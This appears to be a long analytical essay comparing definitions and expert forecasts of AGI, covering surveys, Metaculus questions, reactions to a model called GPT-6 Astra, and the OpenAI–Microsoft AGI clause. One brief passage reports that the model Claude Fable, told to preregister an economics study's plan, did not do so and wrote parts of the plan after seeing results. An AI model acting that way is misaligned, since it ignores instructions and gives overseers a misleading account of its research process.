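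Both figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the third of four surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The 2,778 respondents had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average probability reaches 50 per cent.

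### Every task and every occupation

The survey has two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything. "High-level machine intelligence" exists once machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" requires machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both questions, respondents are told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt. Both are task definitions like OpenAI's, but they require machines to outperform people at "every" task or occupation, while OpenAI's requires only "most".

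The 2023 forecast was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

A machine that can do every task can take in a broken vacuum cleaner, write the ticket, choose the tray and calm the customer, so it can do the clerk's job. The same goes for every other job. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, and perhaps sooner, since people do many things that nobody pays them for. For any year t,

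```
chance of "every occupation" by t  ≥  chance of "every task" by t
```

Running the counter for a year is a task in the ordinary sense of the word, so a clerk's need to organize his day doesn't make his occupation more than its tasks. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations surprising and say they don't know what causes it.

Each researcher answered only one of the two questions, so the difference in forecasts doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. But the questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had similar knowledge and opinions. The difference must therefore come almost entirely from the questions.

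Grace and colleagues suggest several causes. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations comes after others about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that will be among the last to be automated. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may estimate when employers will actually replace people, despite being instructed otherwise. The forecast about mathematics fits the idea that concrete examples matter, because researchers asked about that one hard task gave it a later date than "every task" received. Perhaps few people who read "every" think of the hardest cases.

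In *AI Impacts Survey* (thezvi), a commentator on AI asks whether the respondents really expect machines that do everything better than we do to go largely unused for several generations. Probably very few of them do, but the gap has appeared in every round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 figure for occupations as 122 years, and the latest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

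| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the last round only in September 2026, so its respondents had not seen any model from 2025 or 2026.

### How many years the wording accounts for

In 2023, the forecast was 93 years for "every occupation" and 24 years for "every task". Asking about tasks instead of occupations therefore shortened the forecast by 69 years, or about three-quarters.

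Some of those years come from the way the survey team combined the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at the individual replies without fitting curves or averaging. Among people asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50 per cent, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations, a gap of 50 years. That gap is not purely the effect of the definition, because the preceding questions and the assumption about science also differed.

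Another comparison in the same survey kept the definition fixed and varied the question format. Half the respondents received a probability and supplied the number of years, as above. The other half received a number of years and supplied the probability, for example the chance that machines can do every task within 20 years. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 2040 (17 years away) with the first format and 2057 (34 years away) with the second.

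| Comparison in the 2023 survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|
| Occupations instead of tasks, combined forecast | 69 |
| Occupations instead of tasks, median reply in one format | 50 |
| Supplying a probability instead of a year | 17 |
| Asking in 2022 instead of 2023 | 13 |
| First degree from elsewhere instead of Asia | 11 |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the forecast for tasks changed less over that year than it did when the question's format changed.

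Adamczewski found that people who report such surveys choose to publicize the date for tasks far more than the date for occupations. When he pooled the two and used medians instead of averages, he got 2073. He recommends giving a range, with a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103, although he is unsure about his choice of method.

A change of definition can also move the forecast date for a good reason. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences when machines would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid for. The median forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do 90 per cent of these tasks in 25 years and 99 per cent in 50. These forecasts are consistent, since the last tasks may well be the hardest. But two newspapers could use the same expert's answers to report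 that AGI is 25 or 50 years away, depending on which share of tasks they counted as AGI.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and build a record of accuracy. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and a stricter one about the first general AI system. Each question lists what a single system must be able to do, so that it can be settled without arguing over the word "general". Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* gives the list for the weaker version.

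| Question | What the system must do | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Performance |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to | Performance |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Performance, with limited preparation |
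| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Learning without a teacher |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, using text, images and sound | Performance |
| General | Assemble a complicated model car, given instructions a person could read | Following instructions, possibly learning from them |
| General | Average 90% on a broad exam, with at least 75% in every subject | Performance |
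| General | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Performance |

The system must also be unified, a requirement meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs. It should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it sees in the game.

Only the Atari game clearly requires learning, and its 100-hour limit works like the budget in the instruction definition, but nobody teaches the system. The model car task comes closest to the clerk's situation because the robot starts from a manual written for people. But one successful assembly would be enough, and the developer could have trained the robot on that same kit. Neither question is about when a machine will be able to learn a wide range of jobs from ordinary teaching, so neither date is a forecast for the instruction definition.

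According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, posted in February that models had reportedly met three of the four weaker conditions and that only the Atari game remained. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make it doubtful that this gap exists because machines can perform but can't learn, and a model might fail to meet the condition simply because nobody has arranged the test. Success wouldn't clearly show learning either, because the game dates from 1984 and a full description of its rooms is available online.

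The other three conditions are less settled than the post suggests. It credits GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, presumably because of the result in which judges had five minutes. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with an opponent, and an interrogator who knows where models go wrong can do much better than one who makes small talk. The SAT condition is also in doubt because GPT-4's training data probably contained at least ten of the exams.

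*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus forecasts under the weaker and stricter criteria shortened from 50 years to five. More recently, the median date for weakly general AI has moved later, even as models have improved. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a page on a betting site, gives the median as October 2025 when betting opened. An undated copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, with 1,516 forecasters, shows a median of November 2027, with half of the community's probability between December 2025 and June 2032. By July 2026 the median was August 2028. Forecasters were predicting when a system would meet every condition on a particular list, and one neglected condition can delay that date indefinitely, so the later median presumably doesn't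 mean they had become less impressed with AI.

In July 2026, the median forecast for the stricter question was October 2032, about four years later than for the weaker one. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, calls the stricter definition both too hard and too easy to meet. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a machine could do most remote office work long before it could build the car the definition requires. A machine could also meet all four conditions and still be unable to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea.

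80,000 Hours also gives a case in which two groups used the same definition but forecast different dates. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political events, estimated when AI would meet the Metaculus definition. Their median estimate was a 25 per cent chance by 2048, much later than the Metaculus community expected. This may be partly because they had not seen ChatGPT, but 80,000 Hours also thinks that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

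### A demanding definition with a condition attached

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. Its definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

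The panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year they will agree if they do. They did not forecast when the system itself will exist. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of agreement and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to lose the condition when repeating the date. An expert who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only 40 per cent:

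```
0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40
```

The experts forecast a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, on the condition that it happens at all. With an 80 per cent chance that it happens, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50). A straight line between the two forecasts reaches that level in about 2057, so leaving out the words "if it happens" makes AGI look about seven years closer.

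The date is also oddly late compared with the AI Impacts survey's 2042. The survey's high-level machine intelligence has to do physical work such as plumbing and surgery, and do it more cheaply than people. The institute leaves out physical work and allows a machine to cost five times as much as people, so its AGI should arrive first. Its panel also answered about sixteen months later, when models were much better. The later date must come from something else, such as who was on the panel or the need for a majority to agree. The institute's definition is also unclear, because a footnote in the same post describes AGI as a system that beats top human performance, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

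### Asking whether AGI is already here

Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, a month after Astra's release. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent of them thought AGI already existed. Another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five, while 3.9 per cent thought it impossible. The median respondent therefore expected AGI between about 2029 and 2031, at least a decade before the dates in the larger surveys.

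The definition was much easier to satisfy. The system had to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including some unlike those in its original training. It did not have to do every task, cost less than a person or outperform nine professionals out of ten. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* takes the 22.3 per cent as a sign of continuing disagreement over what AGI means. That is plausible, because although all the respondents had the same definition, they had to decide for themselves how wide "a wide range" is. With so few respondents, the true share could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower, even if Cybernews had chosen them at random.

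In the same poll, 52.4 per cent said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 66 per cent thought it existed already or would within five years. At least 18 per cent must therefore have thought a breakthrough was necessary without expecting a long wait.

In 2025, a survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, found that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is a view about method and gives no date, though people often cite it as evidence that AGI is far off. A researcher could hold this view while expecting someone to add a good long-term memory to language models next year. She might or might not call that addition a breakthrough, so we can't treat the fall from 76 to 52 per cent as a change of mind.

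### Who answers, and what they think they are answering

Forecast dates can depend heavily on which experts are asked. In an early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 came from a list of the most cited AI researchers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) adds that the AGI group was the most willing to reply. Gruetzemacher and colleagues got earlier dates from people at a conference on human-level AI than from people at the two general ones.

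AI Impacts tries to avoid this by writing to every recent author it can find at its chosen venues, keeping the invitation vague and paying those who reply. Even so, 15 per cent took part in 2023 and about 10 per cent in the latest round. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends the results by looking at which groups are missing. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a complete sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. It is harder to correct for missing researchers at the companies that build the most advanced models. They now publish less at those venues, and Portfolio reports that the survey probably includes too few of them. They may well think differently. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D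 and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive progress than those at the leading companies.

We also don't know how many respondents apply the definition they are given. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, which helps identify confusing sentences. But the whole survey takes about 15 minutes, and someone who has used "AGI" for years may read the first line and answer the question she expected. Even careful readers can misread a definition. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, although the survey tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Language models drafted most of their report and researchers at RAND, a policy institute, checked it, but neither caught the mistake.

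After each respondent gives a date, the survey team could ask whether a machine that can do every job would count if no employer had bought it. Respondents who answer "no" have forecast adoption rather than capability, and the team could report their dates separately.

Better wording would not produce agreement, though. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions when the definition is fixed. In Adamczewski's figures, researchers who all answered the same question gave a median chance of 30 per cent that machines would manage every task within 20 years. About one in seven put the chance at 4 per cent or less, and about as many put it at 75 per cent or more.

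## One model judged by several definitions

Forecasters who share a definition can still disagree about the future. People also disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI, although a finished model should be easier to judge because people can test it. In the weeks after OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, people with much the same test results called it AGI, "proto-AGI" or not AGI, and some never explained what they meant by AGI.

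### Claims with and without a definition

At the launch, Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Brockman was more direct in a Stratechery newsletter interview quoted by AGI Society: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

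He named no test, but Diario TI reports that in the same interview he stressed how a system behaves and whether it can learn and adapt. That emphasis is closer to the instruction definition than to his company's charter. He also admitted that the moment of general agreement OpenAI had once imagined never came.

His colleagues gave other answers. Huxiu reports that a week before the launch, Sam Altman told *Time* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. At about the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80 per cent of the way. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the remaining 20 per cent consists of. Business Standard points out that OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim to AGI.

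On 6 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived". He had made the same claim in March. Kahn (2026) noted then, in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, that nobody could agree on what it meant. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived again, again* reports that the March claim relied on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, which isn't evidence under any of the three definitions. Huang also sells the chips these systems run on, which is a good reason to ask him for a definition, though it doesn't make him wrong.

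The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*). In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), however, he accepts that the model is probably a genuine advance. He is pleased that Astra writes down explicit rules for how an unfamiliar environment works, because he has spent nearly a decade arguing that AI needs such symbolic models of the world. He doesn't know how robust this ability is, and he expects Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, where answers are hard to check. His standard for AGI is flexibility in the real world. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this flexibility has always been central to the idea. In Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he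 says Astra has made important progress in areas such as programming but hasn't shown the general abilities that conventional definitions require.

Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, called Astra "a meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published with the model. The foundation also said that a near-perfect score on its games is not proof of AGI, because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, thinks the main thing missing is invention, and *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that ARC-AGI-4 will concentrate on it. The foundation began by measuring learning and is now moving towards the knowledge definition.

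Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI", namely how well a system reasons about new problems and adapts to them. Rebecca Johnson went further and said she didn't believe Astra was AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a better reason for giving no verdict than for giving a negative one, since without a definition she couldn't show that Astra falls short either.

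### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded to Brockman and Huang on 10 September. It compared Astra's public results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, many of them from a survey presented at its 2020 conference. It acknowledged that none of these tests is generally accepted, and it didn't choose a definition. Diario TI reports that the comparison separates direct evaluations of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which the Society found no comparable test.

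For Turing's imitation game, AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models, probably GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations. Somebody would still have to repeat that experiment with Astra.

The Society also relies on earlier GPT models for the Lovelace Test, which Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues named after Ada Lovelace. A machine passes if it originates something its designers can't explain by its design. This test doesn't suit language models very well. Nobody at OpenAI could trace an ordinary sentence of Astra's back through its weights, so if the test requires that much detail, any ordinary sentence passes. If a general explanation is enough, such as "it learned from a great deal of text to write like this", hardly anything Astra writes could pass.

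The Society's list also includes psychometric tests, the kind psychologists give to people. The most developed version for machines is the ten-ability profile, and Astra has no official one. The Piaget-MacGyver Room is a proposal to put a machine in a room with objects and set it problems it hasn't seen before. The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test generates new interactive environments by a fixed procedure and adjusts them to the speed and level of whatever is taking the test. Of the tests Astra has been given, ARC-AGI-3 is the closest to either of these. It evaluates the model directly, and Astra scored 62.7 and 99.9 per cent under the two harnesses.

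Other proposals require a robot body. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* explains the coffee test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Astra works on a computer, so its published scores don't show whether it could pass. For Goertzel's robot student, the closest result is 57.2 per cent, with tools allowed, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, but that result doesn't cover the classes the robot would have to take.

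More evidence bears on Nilsson's employment test. The Society cites figures for operating a computer, office tasks and automated workflows, and a score of 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. All of these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the model. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) adds that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own comparison of models with professionals. A GDPval result would have been the most useful figure for judging Astra by the company's charter.

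The Society also included a list of ten tasks from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They agreed that a system that completed at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem relays Marcus's view that no AI was known to have passed any of them. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Practically everyone alive would fall short of eight, and so would a machine that completed every task except those three.

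OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the AGI claims, but the Society didn't credit Astra with the proof, because Astra had only helped to formalize and check the work of a more capable internal model.

According to Diario TI, the Society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet support the claim that Astra is AGI. This is a reasonable answer to Huang, who offered no evidence, but it is less useful to someone who already has a definition in mind. A person who cares about office work can ignore the coffee test, while someone who thinks making coffee is essential shouldn't be persuaded by any number of good results on other tests.

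### The verdicts side by side

The table below includes a framework, described by Huxiu, that Google DeepMind researchers including Shane Legg published in March 2026. They divide cognition into ten faculties, among them learning, memory and social cognition, and compare machines with ordinary people on each. They also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where tests were most lacking. The table also includes the research firm Forrester's category of "competent AGI", which depends on learning, collaboration and building tools.

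"Partly" means that Astra has shown some of what the definition requires.

| Definition | What counts as achievement | Evidence about Astra | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with little direction | 72.6% on a computer-use test, 41.4% on automated workflows; no result on GDPval | Partly | Blind comparisons with professionals across most kinds of work |
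| Task: ten abilities | All 100 points | No official profile; GPT-5 had 57 points and none for storing memories | Not tested | A full profile, including memory from one day to the next |
| Task: DeepMind's ten faculties | Matching ordinary people in every faculty | Models of March 2026 lagged in learning from experience, long conversations and social understanding | Not tested | Scores for Astra on all ten |
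| Skill acquisition (Chollet) | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of game levels, in the harness that keeps its reasoning | Partly | Equal efficiency outside closed games (yes), or a collapse on a new kind of game (no) |
| Instruction | Learning a wide range of new tasks from ordinary teaching | No suitable experiment | Not tested | Scores close to those of human beginners, or far below them, after the same lessons |
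| Knowledge | Producing knowledge nobody had | Ten open mathematical problems, solved by an internal version | Partly | A checked discovery by the released model (yes), or earlier publication of all ten solutions (no) |
| Forrester's competent AGI | Learning, collaborating and building tools under close supervision | Learns within a session; collaborates unreliably | Yes | Failure to learn within a session on ordinary work |

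Astra meets only the least demanding definition. Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri, the analysts behind it, concede that Astra's learning lasts for only one session and that it needs close supervision. "Just barely competent" is a fair description of a clerk with those limitations, but he wouldn't keep his job for long. Forrester accuses independent experts of moving the goalposts, and notes that Marcus helped write the ten-ability definition before turning to his ten tasks.

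This complaint has some merit. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, and describes cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that we think less of each ability once a machine has it. But people can also have a good reason to change a test. Chess was no longer a good test of general intelligence once Deep Blue had won at it without being broadly intelligent.

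Whether Astra meets the knowledge criterion depends on what counts as Astra. On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal version had solved ten open mathematical problems, including one unsolved since 1999, and released 249 pages of manuscripts with computer-checkable proofs. Huxiu credits this work to Astra and cites an earlier claim to show why checking matters. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems. OpenAI deleted the post after the mathematician who maintained the list pointed out that the model had only found solutions in existing papers. A formal proof protects against mistakes in the argument, but someone still has to search the literature to find out whether the argument was already published.

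Nobody has tested Astra, or any other model of late 2026, in the way the instruction definition calls for. The closest thing is an OpenAI demonstration in which someone changing careers asks for a job-hunting website. The previous model worked silently for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into, as a good pupil does when the teacher leaves something out. Still, this is one example, chosen and edited by the company that sells the model, and it contains no lesson or score.

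The missing experiment would not be very expensive. Suppose independent judges chose 20 jobs after the model's release and taught each one to Astra and to 30 human beginners, over two days. That requires 600 beginners, and at $200 a day each they would cost $240,000. If Astra matched the median beginner on 15 of the 20 jobs, that would be good evidence that it can learn most jobs of the kind the judges chose. A model that could really learn only half of them would do that well by luck about 2 per cent of the time:

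```
chance of 15 or more successes out of 20, at 50% each = 0.021
```

Some definitions raise questions that the table doesn't cover. Mondaq's *Special Edition* proposes four successively higher thresholds for AGI: reasoning, acting in the world, an inner life, and social and moral behaviour. It says current AI has reached the first but is a long way from the second. There is no direct test for an inner life, so Astra's scores are little help to anyone who requires consciousness for AGI. Bauschard, who arrived at "proto-AGI", lists six senses of "AGI", including the beginning of an era. Brockman may have meant this sense at the launch. It is hard to refute, because an era can begin with a machine that fails every test in the table.

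### "Jagged AGI"

Later in the autumn, Ethan Mollick judged another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He first defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He noted that this excludes physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. His verdict was "almost", or "Jagged AGI", meaning that the model is better than experts at some things and well behind them at others, often within the same task.

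Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for this. Fable studied the keyboard's software until it understood the lights and controls, then wrote six games that worked on the first try. He also told it to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year. Fable screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to design a service for equipment sellers. Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

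In another trial, Mollick had Fable rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next began as a children's game about ringing bells. Fable made each correction within minutes, but Mollick had to find all the problems himself.

This counts against Fable by Mollick's definition, because an expert course designer would have seen that the first version was dull. It is more encouraging by the instruction definition, because a few blunt remarks in ordinary language were enough to improve the work. But he didn't then ask for a course on another poet, so we can't tell whether Fable learned what he wanted or only fixed that one course.

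Fable also wrote an economics paper, choosing the question and finding the data itself. It estimated that company registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, without a comparable rise in later signs of business activity. If this finding is new and correct, it is a small success under the knowledge definition. Mollick thought the paper was close to a real contribution, but it was 182 pages long and no human had fully checked it. He had also asked Fable to register its plan in advance, but Fable did not, and it wrote parts of the plan after seeing some results.

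### A proof and a driving lesson

On 22 November, two days after Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Elon Musk said on X that "undeniable superintelligence" had arrived. Yann LeCun answered a few hours later that we still don't have level 5 self-driving cars, which can drive themselves anywhere in all conditions. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. El Cronista, which reports the exchange, notes that Musk didn't say which model he meant.

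Musk was using something like the knowledge definition, and his evidence was a famous theorem. LeCun was asking how much practice a system needs to learn an ordinary skill. Each could accept the other's facts, because a machine could help prove the hypothesis and still need far more driving practice than a teenager.

LeCun's comparison is a little unfair, though. The teenager has spent 17 years watching traffic, judging distances and learning what pedestrians do, all of which would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's measure. She also wouldn't meet the level 5 standard after 20 hours, since few new drivers can cope with every road in all weather. LeCun's point is stronger against the word "superintelligence" than against "AGI", because a single common skill that a system can't learn refutes the claim that it is far better than people at everything.

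### Scoring the definitions themselves

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, instead evaluates the definitions. Its framework, DAF-AGI, groups them into families by the unit of achievement each one uses. It then scores each family on five criteria for how well it would work as a public standard, and examines who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who may change the rules. The comparison with industrial safety is apt because other people have reason to check a standard written by the company it regulates, even though the standard may be good.

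The preprint applies the families of definitions to the strong claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Family | Unit of achievement | Does it certify the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Doing tasks | Yes |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence of replacement |
| Capability levels | Place on a scale such as DeepMind's | No |
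| Psychometric | Profile of mental abilities | No |
| Skill acquisition | Efficiency of learning | No |
| Deflationary | None | Declines to answer yes or no |

AI has arrived only under the performance family of definitions, which is unsurprising because the claim itself is about performance on "many" tasks. The claim gains its force from the phrase "well-educated adult," which sounds like the demanding psychometric standard. But that standard requires a full profile, while the claim requires only good results on many tasks.

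Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, and says independent scorers still need to try the framework. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24 per cent. Astra's results might change the verdict for skill acquisition, though probably not for the psychometric family until someone publishes a profile. Neither the instruction definition nor the knowledge definition has a family of its own. The instruction definition would presumably go under skill acquisition, and the framework would then not distinguish between being taught a job and working it out alone.

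### The word in a contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on who could declare that AGI had arrived. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and later raised its commitment to $13 billion in total, in exchange for commercial rights to the models. According to Huxiu, OpenAI insisted that Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The reasoning was that AGI was too important to belong to one company. But the contract never clearly defined AGI, so the decision was left to OpenAI, which stood to gain from the declaration.

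In 2023 the companies added a trigger of around $100 billion in profit. This was much easier to measure but had little to do with intelligence, since a modest system with a billion paying customers could reach it and a brilliant one that OpenAI gave away never would.

A new agreement on 28 October 2025 took the final decision away from OpenAI by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep rights to models through 2032 even if the panel verified one. Scientific American asked how the panel would decide. The panel would have faced the same choice as the AGI Society, but its answer would have moved money between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the charter's definition, the members would have needed evidence about most kinds of paid work and would have had to decide whether "most" refers to jobs or to pay.

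In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the procedure remained unchanged, but in April they removed the AGI triggers, before anyone had to apply them. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and revenue sharing until 2030, whatever OpenAI says about AGI. At the Astra launch, a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, which a year earlier could have had consequences under the agreement. He replied that the term no longer had any connection with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission, or a spiritual concept.

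## Whether the disagreement is only about words

Since April 2026, nothing in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI has depended on whether a model is AGI. People still argue about whether models are AGI, and some of them may disagree only about how to use the word. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a way to tell whether a disagreement is only about words.

In an old example from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree always stays between them. People can disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does in the sense that he passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but not in the sense of getting behind its back. Chalmers would ban the phrase "go round" and ask the two sides to find some part of their original argument that they still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute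 was at least partly about the world; otherwise it was verbal.

### The dispute without the word "AI"

Suppose the owner of the repair shop says that AI has arrived, because Astra can do most office work as well as a professional. Her brother says it hasn't, because nobody can train Astra the way she trained the clerk. If they can't use the words "AI", "AGI" or "intelligence", her claim is only that Astra does the office work, and his is only that if she tells Astra about the pumps in October, it will get similar cases wrong in the spring. If each accepts the other's claim, they agree about Astra and have only been using "AI" differently. Musk and LeCun may have been doing the same when one pointed to a proof and the other to a driving lesson.

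But she may think Astra's notes will be good enough to last until spring. In that case they disagree about what a machine will do, and a month of corrections followed by new tickets would settle it. They might also disagree about how many of its own mistakes Astra would catch in a week alone at the counter.

Sometimes one has to ban a second word. The owner says Astra has learned the rule about pumps, because the rule is in its notes. Her brother says it hasn't, because its weights haven't changed. Both know where the rule is. Without the word "learned", they can ask whether Astra will apply the rule correctly to a broken hose that she never mentioned.

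"Interpolate" causes similar trouble. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, some readers argue that language models can only interpolate, which means handling cases that lie between the ones they have seen. Another reader replies that this is hard to define for such models. If each repair ticket consisted of one number, such as the appliance's age, a new ticket would fall between the lowest and highest of 100 old ones 99 times out of 101. If each ticket consisted of 100 independent numbers, all of them would fall within their old ranges only about one time in seven:

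```
(99/101)^100 ≈ 0.135
```

A language model's input has many more dimensions than that, so by this measure nearly everything it does with new material is extrapolation. It is more useful to ask whether a model can solve a particular kind of problem that doesn't resemble anything in its training data.

Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, raises a factual question that doesn't depend on how these words are defined. Law professors have found that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because the models were trained on judges' written opinions but not on their unwritten reasons. An experimenter could check by having a judge explain those reasons to one copy of a model and comparing its decisions with those of a copy that wasn't given the explanation.

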